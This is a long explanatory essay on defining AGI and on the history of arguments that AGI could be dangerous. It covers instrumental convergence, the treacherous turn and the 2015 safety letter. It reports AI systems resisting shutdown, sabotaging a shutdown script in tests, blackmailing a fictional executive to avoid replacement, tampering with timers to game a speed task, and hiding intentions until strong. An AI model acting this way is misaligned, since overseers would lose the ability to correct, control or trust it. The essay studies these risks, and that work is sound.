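3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
5. Superhuman: better than everyone

A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance is compared with that of people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged against that of fluent writers. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and competing models at level 1, "Emerging AGI". These models were already competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most other tasks. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that Morris and colleagues thought best matched many older ideas of AGI.

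Those ratings are now out of date, and they were approximate even at the time because there was no standard set of tasks to base them on. Their meaning is also open to dispute. The framework rated the leading language models as competent narrow systems for a few tasks and as emerging general ones overall, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as having classed the systems of 2023 as competent narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI.

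*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and gives systems a numerical score against that standard. The score is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities to machines, gave each a tenth of the total score, and described tasks for the narrower abilities within them. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

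| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI's models had improved most in on-the-spot reasoning, followed by mathematics and auditory processing. The zero for memory storage reflects failure at tasks that most people would find easy, such as recalling an address or the plot of a story they heard the day before. Developers can partly compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this becomes expensive and fails for work that builds up over weeks. They call such workarounds "capability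 contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

The total should not be read as the distance to AGI. Equal weights are one choice among many, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 per cent and still have no long-term memory, which would severely limit what it could do. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the problem that the total is an arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores, which lets strengths offset failures. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored zero on one ability. The specialist in the Legg–Hutter example benefited in the same way, because that measure also adds scores together.

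Tests designed for people may not work on machines. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a computer might contain nothing but algorithms for answering the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed list of questions and by advising testers to rephrase questions that a model may have seen in training. This makes the test harder to game but leaves more to the tester's judgement. Full marks represent mastery of every ability tested, a standard that many people with degrees would presumably not meet.

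*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind proposal that Legg also co-wrote, would compare machines with real adults instead of that imagined one. A broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The tests would be private, so that developers could not train on them, and an independent body would check the results. The tests would cover ten faculties, including some that Hendrycks and colleagues did not score separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the machine beat on each faculty.

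Burnell and colleagues have so far only proposed this method. The three profiles they present are of hypothetical systems, and they acknowledge that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also do not set a pass mark. Few people would score above the human median on all ten faculties, yet they would want further scrutiny even of a system that scored at the 99th percentile on all ten.

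Burnell and colleagues also had to decide what to test. A modern AI system is a model plus instructions, software tools and sometimes other models, and the researchers would test the whole system because that is what people use. But if the system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures how much it remembers. The same question arises when a person uses a calculator, though we rarely have to settle it to decide whether the person is generally intelligent.

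### Three verdicts on one model

Whether GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. It is no longer the newest model, but it has been evaluated on several quite different tests.

The most permissive definition comes from the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. They argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn new tasks from a few examples. GPT-5.5 can do all of this better than those models, so it is an AGI by their definition.

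The leading AI models are not AGI by Chollet's definition, although the answer depends on which version of his test is used. Dupple's *Super Human AI in 2026* (2026), a technology blog's survey from May, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of static grid puzzles on which the human baseline is 60 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploring an unfamiliar interactive puzzle, the leading models scored under 1 per cent and people scored 100 per cent. A system that acquired new skills as efficiently as a person should not have so much trouble with a new format.

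OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but this definition gives no clear way to tell whether a system qualifies. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 led GDPval-AA, a test of office work such as writing documents and preparing spreadsheets, with a rating of 1785. Like a chess rating, this is based on head-to-head comparisons, with another AI model judging the outputs of different models. The rating shows that GPT-5.5 did these tasks better than its rivals, but not that it did them better than an office worker or that it could do most jobs.

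These verdicts can go out of date at different speeds. The marketing agency Green Flag Digital's *Top AI Models and LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reported in August that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored about 92 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of other models on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet has said that we will know AGI has arrived when we can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, a high score on one version of the test mainly shows that a new version is needed.

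Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested against several definitions the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind levels, the psychological scoring and Chollet's approach. The result under the economic definition was undecided for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally matters less than how much the answers differed on the same evidence.

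### Is the concept well defined?

Aguilera Briones concludes, more strongly, that "AGI" has no single shared referent. Breadth of performance, a psychological profile and speed of learning are different quantities, so more data about a machine will not make these competing measures of AGI converge. Estimates of a mountain's height, by contrast, should converge as instruments improve, because the mountain has only one height.

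The way researchers argue offers some evidence for this. When a Microsoft team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, critics largely accepted the account of what the model could do but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. Aguilera Briones compares AGI with the philosopher W. B. Gallie's essentially contested concepts, which people keep arguing over because they use the words to evaluate as well as describe. To call something intelligent is partly to say that its abilities are the ones that matter, and measurements cannot settle that. Whoever sets the definition also decides when a company may announce success, or when a law or contract that mentions AGI takes effect.

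Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think the term "AGI" does harm. Because it sounds familiar, people assume they agree on a goal when they do not. Vague goals also make for weak experiments, since almost any result can count as progress. And the word "general" lets researchers put off deciding which tasks a system is for and who should benefit. They call this "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

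The usual reply is that a term can be useful without a sharp boundary. The Dartmouth founders started a field without an agreed test for intelligence. Morris and colleagues accept that definitions of AGI conflict but argue that the concept is useful for naming a goal many researchers share, expressing a prediction that AI will become more general, and helping to identify the point at which extreme risks might appear. None of these uses requires an exact threshold. For example, a researcher can tell that a system that learns a new game from its rules is more general than AlphaGo without knowing where AGI begins.

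The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to contested concepts as such. They note that "privacy" and "fairness" are contested too, and that disagreement has helped the idea of privacy adapt to new technology. They also exempt Morris and colleagues from the charge of pretending that there is a consensus. Aguilera Briones limits his complaint to claims and decisions that depend on the label "AGI", and accepts that research on the behavior and risks of AI systems can continue without the label.

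The objection therefore seems right about announcements that AGI has or has not arrived, which mean little unless the speaker names a definition. It is a less persuasive reason to drop the word from research, where a rough direction is often enough. Even there, the word's vagueness is a drawback, because several of the definitions imply different goals. A laboratory that aims for high scores on existing jobs may neglect a system's ability to learn new ones.

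For planning, the vague term "AGI" is most useful alongside more specific ones. Hendrycks and colleagues list several other kinds of AI that governments might care about, including AI that can engineer a pandemic virus, AI that can attack power grids, AI that can sustain and defend itself, and AI that can do all of AI research without human help. Some of these could arrive before AGI. A system could be able to design a dangerous virus but not remember yesterday's conversation, so a government that waited for a perfect score before taking precautions might wait too long.

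## Why did some researchers think AGI would be dangerous?

By 2014 a small group of researchers had developed an argument that AGI could lead to human extinction even if nobody who built or used it meant any harm. It has five main premises:

1. People can build AGI.
2. AGI could lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly.
3. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
4. Most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown.
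5. It is hard to specify a goal that a very capable machine could safely pursue.

If all five are true, a superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal could compete with people for energy, materials and control, and people would probably lose. Gubrud had worried about governments using intelligent machines against each other, while the later argument is about machines that nobody controls. It does not depend on the machines being conscious or hostile.

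### Who developed the argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described the central idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once a machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow that could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

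Good returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design even better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit that condition. He still believed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

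The organisation that did most to develop the argument began by trying to build such a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a contributor to Goertzel's book, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Foresight Institute's early announcement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as directly implementing the Singularity, a popular name for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence.

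Within about three years, Yudkowsky had gradually concluded that such a machine would not share human values unless someone worked out how to give them to it. His 2001 document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* already asked whether the new mind would be benevolent, but it also described how to design one that was. Later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and shifted from public writing to technical research in 2013. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until researchers know how to make it safe.

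The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro contributed most to the fourth premise, with a paper for the 2008 AGI conference in Memphis. Nick Bostrom gave the third and fourth premises their usual names and set out the whole argument in a book. In 2005 he had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford to study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Shane Legg connected these writers with the people trying to build AGI. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century.

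### From AGI to superintelligence

The case for the first premise is that brains are physical systems and that evolution has already produced general intelligence once. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) adds that the genus *Homo* is only about 2.8 million years old, a short time for natural selection, so whatever separates people from chimpanzees cannot be extremely complicated. This is better evidence that the last step to human intelligence was small than that the earlier steps were, so it is little help to an engineer who cannot yet build a chimpanzee's mind.

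There is also no obvious reason for intelligence to stop at the human level. MIRI compared the idea that it must stop there to the idea that aeroplanes could not fly faster than birds. It also noted that physics seems to allow a simulated brain to run thousands of times faster than a real one.

Generality matters here because AI research is a cognitive task. AlphaGo became better at Go by playing against itself, but no better at designing Go programs. An AGI could by definition do the work of the people who built it, so an improved AGI could go on to improve itself further.

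Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as an open question about returns on investment. He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. Suppose that one unit of improvement in an AI enables it to find another *k* units, which enable it to find *k* × *k* more, and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total approaches 2 and progress stops. If *k* stays above 1, each round is bigger than the last. Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

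- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each gain costs far more than the one before. If improvement grew only as the logarithm of effort, a million units of work would yield 6 units of improvement, and putting those 6 back in would raise the total to about 6.000003.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI speeds up the economy without any single system getting far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson predicted that the world economy might double in somewhere between a month and a year, which would be extremely disruptive but would leave people some time to react.
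- **Explosion (*k* well above 1 on a short timescale).** One system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computing power, and improves enormously before anyone can respond.

The time each round takes matters as much as *k*. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a few neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for a new chip factory would improve much more slowly than one that only had to edit its own code. Gubrud's argument about assemblers depended on the same distinction.

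The historical evidence is ambiguous about whether AI self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion or fizzle out. Yudkowsky, who favours the explosion view, pointed out that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each improvement in our ancestors' brains. But he also noted that chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, as one would expect if self-improvement fizzled out. Better algorithms, however, had recently helped these programs more than better hardware.

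Progress might also speed up with little warning. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out that human work would become the bottleneck as machines took over more of AI development. Development would go only twice as fast if machines did half of the work instantly, but about a hundred times as fast if they did 99 per cent of it. Years of modest acceleration could therefore create a false sense of security.

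### Intelligence, goals and shutdown

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a superintelligence could lack the wisdom and kindness many people expect of it. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of this skill can go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

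Yudkowsky defended the thesis with a hypothetical machine. A program would accurately predict how many paperclips would result from any action, and motors connected to it would always carry out the action with the highest number. Better predictions would make the machine better at producing paperclips, but they would not give it any other goal.

Bostrom argued that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it would need to recognise moral facts and act on them. A philosopher might object that a fully rational being would do both. In Bostrom's view, a machine without that faculty would be irrational in some deeper sense, but no less powerful.

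The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. It does not show that the minds people build are likely to have bad goals, since developers do not choose minds at random. Bostrom accepted that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that valued human welfare. But the thesis implies that developers cannot rely on intelligence alone to make a machine safe.

The fourth premise is why an apparently harmless goal could still be dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it will play no more chess, so any plan that prevents this scores better than one that allows it. More computers would help it play better, so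 it has a reason to acquire them even if they belong to someone else. If someone changed its goal to playing draughts, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The intermediate goals he listed were self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal might not prevent this. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking did not set back its goals.

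Bostrom was more cautious than Omohundro in some respects. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people have no urge to file their tax returns even though doing so helps with most of their plans. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove every irrationality that an opponent could exploit, but Bostrom saw little reason for a system to do so unless it expected to meet such opponents. Bostrom also listed cases in which an agent might change its own goals, for example to convince others that it would keep a promise. He acknowledged that powerful rivals would complicate his analysis in ways nobody fully understood.

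This premise also depends on generality. An ordinary chess program only chooses moves on a board, so it cannot plan around an off switch, however well it plays. Omohundro's robot can, because its broad model of the world includes its own hardware and the people who might unplug it.

### The difficulty of specifying a goal

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) gives two reasons why it is hard to give a machine a good goal. Human values are complex, so no short instruction captures them. A machine told to make people happy might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains as strongly as possible. Values are also fragile, meaning that leaving one out could ruin the result. MIRI compared this with dialling nine of the ten digits of a telephone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. A civilisation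 with almost all human values but very little sense of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever.

More sophisticated goals have similar problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains to make their preferences easier to satisfy. Omohundro pointed out that if a chess robot's goal is to increase the number in its record of games won, the easiest way is to change the number.

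A narrow system with a badly specified goal usually fails in a narrow way, such as by losing games. A general system has many more ways to satisfy the wording of an instruction without doing what its author meant, and it will find more of them as it becomes more capable. One proposed remedy was to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, instead of giving it a list of values. In 2013 MIRI would not have known how to do this even with infinite computing power.

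Today's language models can usually tell what a person means by an ambiguous request, which makes one part of the problem look easier. MIRI anticipated this ability in 2015, writing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be able to figure out our intentions, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* combined these premises and brought the argument to a much wider audience. If one project's AI improved quickly enough, it might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to overcome all opposition. People would probably not endorse the AI's goal on reflection, because simple goals are easier to specify than human values. The AI would also have reasons to remove people, because they might threaten it and because it could use the materials they are made of.

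Testing might not reveal a dangerous system in time. While a system was weak, cooperation would be the best way to pursue almost any goal, so a dangerous system could behave just like a safe one. It might then stop cooperating once it became strong enough, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn." He thought catastrophe was a plausible default outcome if nobody solved the control problem first.

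### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Most AI researchers were not convinced that AGI would be dangerous. In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI. Its three groups examined long-term outcomes, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni but none of the main proponents of the risk argument.

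After months of discussion, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough, whereas AI researchers were often disappointed by their field's progress.

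The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention to shorter-term problems, such as privacy and malicious software that could learn about its victims. But it recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

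The interim report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed, but weak evidence against the argument, because it does not give the panel's reasons. Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012) was a reprint in a book about the singularity and included two responses. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, thought brain-inspired methods such as deep learning might lead to a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove a "historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the term "singularity", was friendlier to the report and agreed that better collaboration between people and software was important.

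Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the origins of that longer project to the panel. The AAAI published another report on the future of the field in March 2025. AGI was the subject of the first public discussion of the report's chapters, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

### Proposed responses

Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, reviewed proposals for dealing with the risk. Some would change how society handles AGI, some would confine the machine from outside, and some would build safety into its design.

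The regulatory options ranged from mild to drastic:

- Review boards, like those that oversee medical research, could restrict or ban dangerous AGI projects. The American judge Richard Posner proposed a federal board for research that might threaten human survival.
- Under an international treaty, states would have to regulate or suspend research once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern.
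- Governments could fund safety research instead of regulating. Legg suggested an organisation that would work like a venture capitalist, backing promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.
- Mass surveillance, perhaps with the help of AI, could detect secret projects.
- Governments could ban AGI research or limit the power of computer chips.

Sotala and Yampolskiy saw serious obstacles to all of these. There was no clear line between narrow AI and AGI that a law could use. A single country that refused to cooperate could defeat the scheme, and many would be tempted to refuse because of AGI's military and economic value. They still supported regulation in general, because an arms race seemed one of the worst possibilities, but they rejected permanent bans as unworkable for such a useful technology. They noted the view that AGI would be easier to develop in secret than nuclear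 weapons. That now looks less likely for the most advanced models, because they require huge data centres. This requirement also supports another suggestion in the survey, that governments could control AI through the few factories able to make advanced chips.

They also thought ways to confine an AGI were worth developing, at least as a first line of defence. One option was an "oracle" that only answers questions. But they doubted that owners would keep it limited to answering questions, since competition rewards systems that act without waiting for people. Automated share trading had already become too fast for a person to approve each decision.

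### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have in ever greater amounts. Hanson has argued that the human mind may be a collection of special-purpose modules, in which case computers will keep improving at particular tasks but there is no generality for them to acquire. The physicist David Deutsch held that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could only think faster. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, argued that a society of many minds will always outperform one mind. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, but this does not refute any of these arguments because it does not show that anything could increase without limit.

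MIRI replied that people readily master subjects that were completely foreign to their ancestors, which would be surprising if their minds had only separate modules for ancestral tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that the danger does not depend on there being a single scale of intelligence. A machine that merely thought faster than people, and could run as millions of well-coordinated copies, might still gain enormous power. This is a good reply to the claim that such machines would be harmless, but it does not show that an intelligence explosion would follow, because faster thinking and more copies would not necessarily produce the better ideas that each new round of improvement needs.

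Others expected engineers to correct dangerous behaviour as they built more capable systems. Companies test products, customers reject ones that misunderstand them, and each generation of AI would teach developers something about the next. Safety work might also be more effective later, when researchers knew what AGI looked like. Replies to this view include Bostrom's treacherous turn and the possibility of sudden acceleration. Omohundro also argued that an intelligent system would treat restrictions as problems to solve.

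The treacherous turn requires a system that has a long-term goal, understands that people are testing it and can hide its intentions. These traits may not all appear at once, so developers might catch early, clumsy attempts at deception. But developers would have to fix the cause of the deception, because training a system only to avoid detectable deception could teach it to deceive more skilfully.

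A related objection is that machines would find it more profitable to trade with people than to fight them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with the example of Britain's working horses, which fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924 after engines had replaced many of them. Horses could still do useful work, but its value no longer covered the cost of their feed. It is harder to establish that an AI could overpower humanity, and MIRI called this the most uncertain of its four claims.

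The most common objection was that the concern was premature. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that speculation about AGI distracted people from more immediate threats. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that most people accept that the danger from asteroids is worth studying, although even a high estimate puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in a century below 0.1 per cent. AGI seemed much more likely than that, though experts disagreed widely about when to expect it.

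The comparison justifies some research, but it does not show how much, or whether research done decades early would be useful. Ng's point was stronger on whether early research would be useful, because nobody in 2015 knew what kind of system to make safe. Ng also assumed there would be plenty of time.

### Tests on real models

In 2014 nobody could test most of these premises, because no AI system understood enough about its situation to plan how to avoid being switched off. Researchers can now run some tests on language models.

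In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference disappeared in their tests when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The models did sometimes treat shutdown as an obstacle to a goal, as Omohundro had predicted, but ambiguous instructions seem to explain this better than a general tendency towards self-preservation.

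That year, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Many blackmailed a fictional executive when this seemed the only way to avoid replacement. The scenarios left the models few other options, so the results show that models can reason this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

The evidence on specifying goals is clearer. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that models asked to make programs run faster sometimes tampered with the timer instead. This is the same failure as Omohundro's chess robot changing its record of wins. Another experiment that year bears on orthogonality because a model's abilities did not prevent a change in its apparent aims. After researchers trained the model, which was already capable, to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

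Nobody has settled whether an intelligence explosion will happen. AI systems now write code and run experiments for AI research, so part of Good's loop exists, but people still build the chip factories and power stations. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's arithmetic, those slower stages limit how much the whole process can speed up.

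## What made AGI a public issue in 2014 and 2015?

AGI became a public issue after several famous people, above all the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, took up an argument that had mostly interested small institutes. It helped that deep learning was producing impressive results and that Google had just paid several hundred million dollars for DeepMind, whose founders wanted to build AGI. By the end of 2015 there had been a major conference, two open letters and a programme of academic safety grants, and Musk had helped start a laboratory, OpenAI. The term "AGI" was rarely used, and most of the people involved wrote about "superintelligence", "human-level AI" or just "AI".

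### From the DeepMind purchase to Puerto Rico

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, but would not disclose the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a news agency report, cited estimates of $400 million to $500 million. BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) later put the price at £400 million, which was more than $600 million at the time.

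Journalists explained Google's purchase of DeepMind in ordinary commercial terms. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, described it as a step towards predicting what users want before they ask. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted it as Google's ninth robotics-oriented purchase in little over a year, and a small one compared with the $3.2 billion Google had paid for Nest, a maker of smart-home devices. DeepMind's website mentioned "general-purpose learning algorithms", but it listed simulations, e-commerce and games as their first commercial uses.

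The warnings reached a wide audience that spring, when the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas. On 1 May the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that dismissing superhuman machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history".

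Hawking and colleagues began with autonomous weapons and economic disruption, then moved on to machines that could repeatedly improve their own design. They argued that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They imagined an alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. People would surely prepare for that, they argued, but they could name only four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the arrival of superhuman AI. In the comparison the aliens are certain to be coming, whereas sceptics disputed that superhuman AI was.

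Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, presented the argument in a book that people could recommend. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he likened AI to "summoning the demon", and the phrase still appeared three months later in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

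The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston that works on existential risks, brought the two sides together. Tegmark was its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was among its founders. The institute held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four main sessions. Two were on economics and law. The other two, which took up all of Sunday, were "Creating human-level AI: how and when?" and "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

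The guest list was more unusual than the programme. The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 had included none of the main proponents of the risk argument. In San Juan, its co-chair Bart Selman spoke in the same session as Bostrom and Musk, and Legg and Yudkowsky joined the discussion panel. The other co-chair, Eric Horvitz, was on the organising committee with DeepMind's three founders and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission. Even so, Wired soon published *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), which called it remarkable that someone of Musk's stature had addressed a kind of meeting that had long been "the domain of obscure academics".

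### The January letter and its research priorities

The institute released an open letter on 11 January. More than 70 people had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. They included Horvitz, DeepMind's founders and AAAI president Tom Dietterich, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time the AAAI's magazine printed it late that year, and eventually more than 11,000.

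The text is mild. The full version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research to make "increasingly capable" AI systems robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "superintelligence" or "AGI", and it does not propose regulation or slower research. It comes closest to discussing the long term when it favourably mentions the AAAI panel, which had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

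AGI does appear in the longer document attached to the letter, though under other names. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), gives roughly equal space to short-term and long-term research. The short-term half covers unemployment, the law on self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and four technical problems. The long-term half returns to those four problems for systems that learn "with humanlike breadth" and surpass people in most cognitive tasks, which is a fair description of AGI.

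| Problem | Example from existing technology | Example for very general systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Checking an operating system's core mathematically for errors | Checking a system that repeatedly rewrites itself |
| Validity: does the specification describe what people want? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to clean it up again | A system that takes control of its own reward signal |
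| Security: can anyone manipulate the system? | Software flaws such as the Heartbleed bug | Containing a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control: can people correct the system once it is running? | Passing control between a self-driving car and its driver | Building a system that does not resist being shut down |

Some of the long-term problems are harder versions of the short-term ones. A vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible has a badly written goal, and so does a far more capable machine that takes control of its reward signal. Others are new, such as how a program could prove that its improved successor is reliable. The program would need to trust a system of logic about as strong as its own, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious way of doing that. Russell and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome this.

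"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) argued that a modest investment in safety research was justified even if AGI was neither near nor likely, as long as its probability was more than negligible. It compared this to insuring a home against an unlikely fire. To warn against confident dismissal, it noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance comparison is reasonable but limited, because an insurer pays a known sum after a fire, and nobody could say what this research would be worth if AGI arrived.

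With this framing, a researcher who thought AGI was centuries away could sign out of concern about self-driving cars. Oren Etzioni is the clearest case. He signed even though he had published an essay in December 2014 arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them, and that popular fears confused intelligence with autonomy. Goertzel signed too, as did three leaders of deep learning, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone thought safety research respectable, but it reveals little about their views on AGI. People worried about AGI did gain something from the long-term half of the priorities document, which cited Bostrom's book repeatedly and treated resistance to shutdown as a problem for computer scientists.

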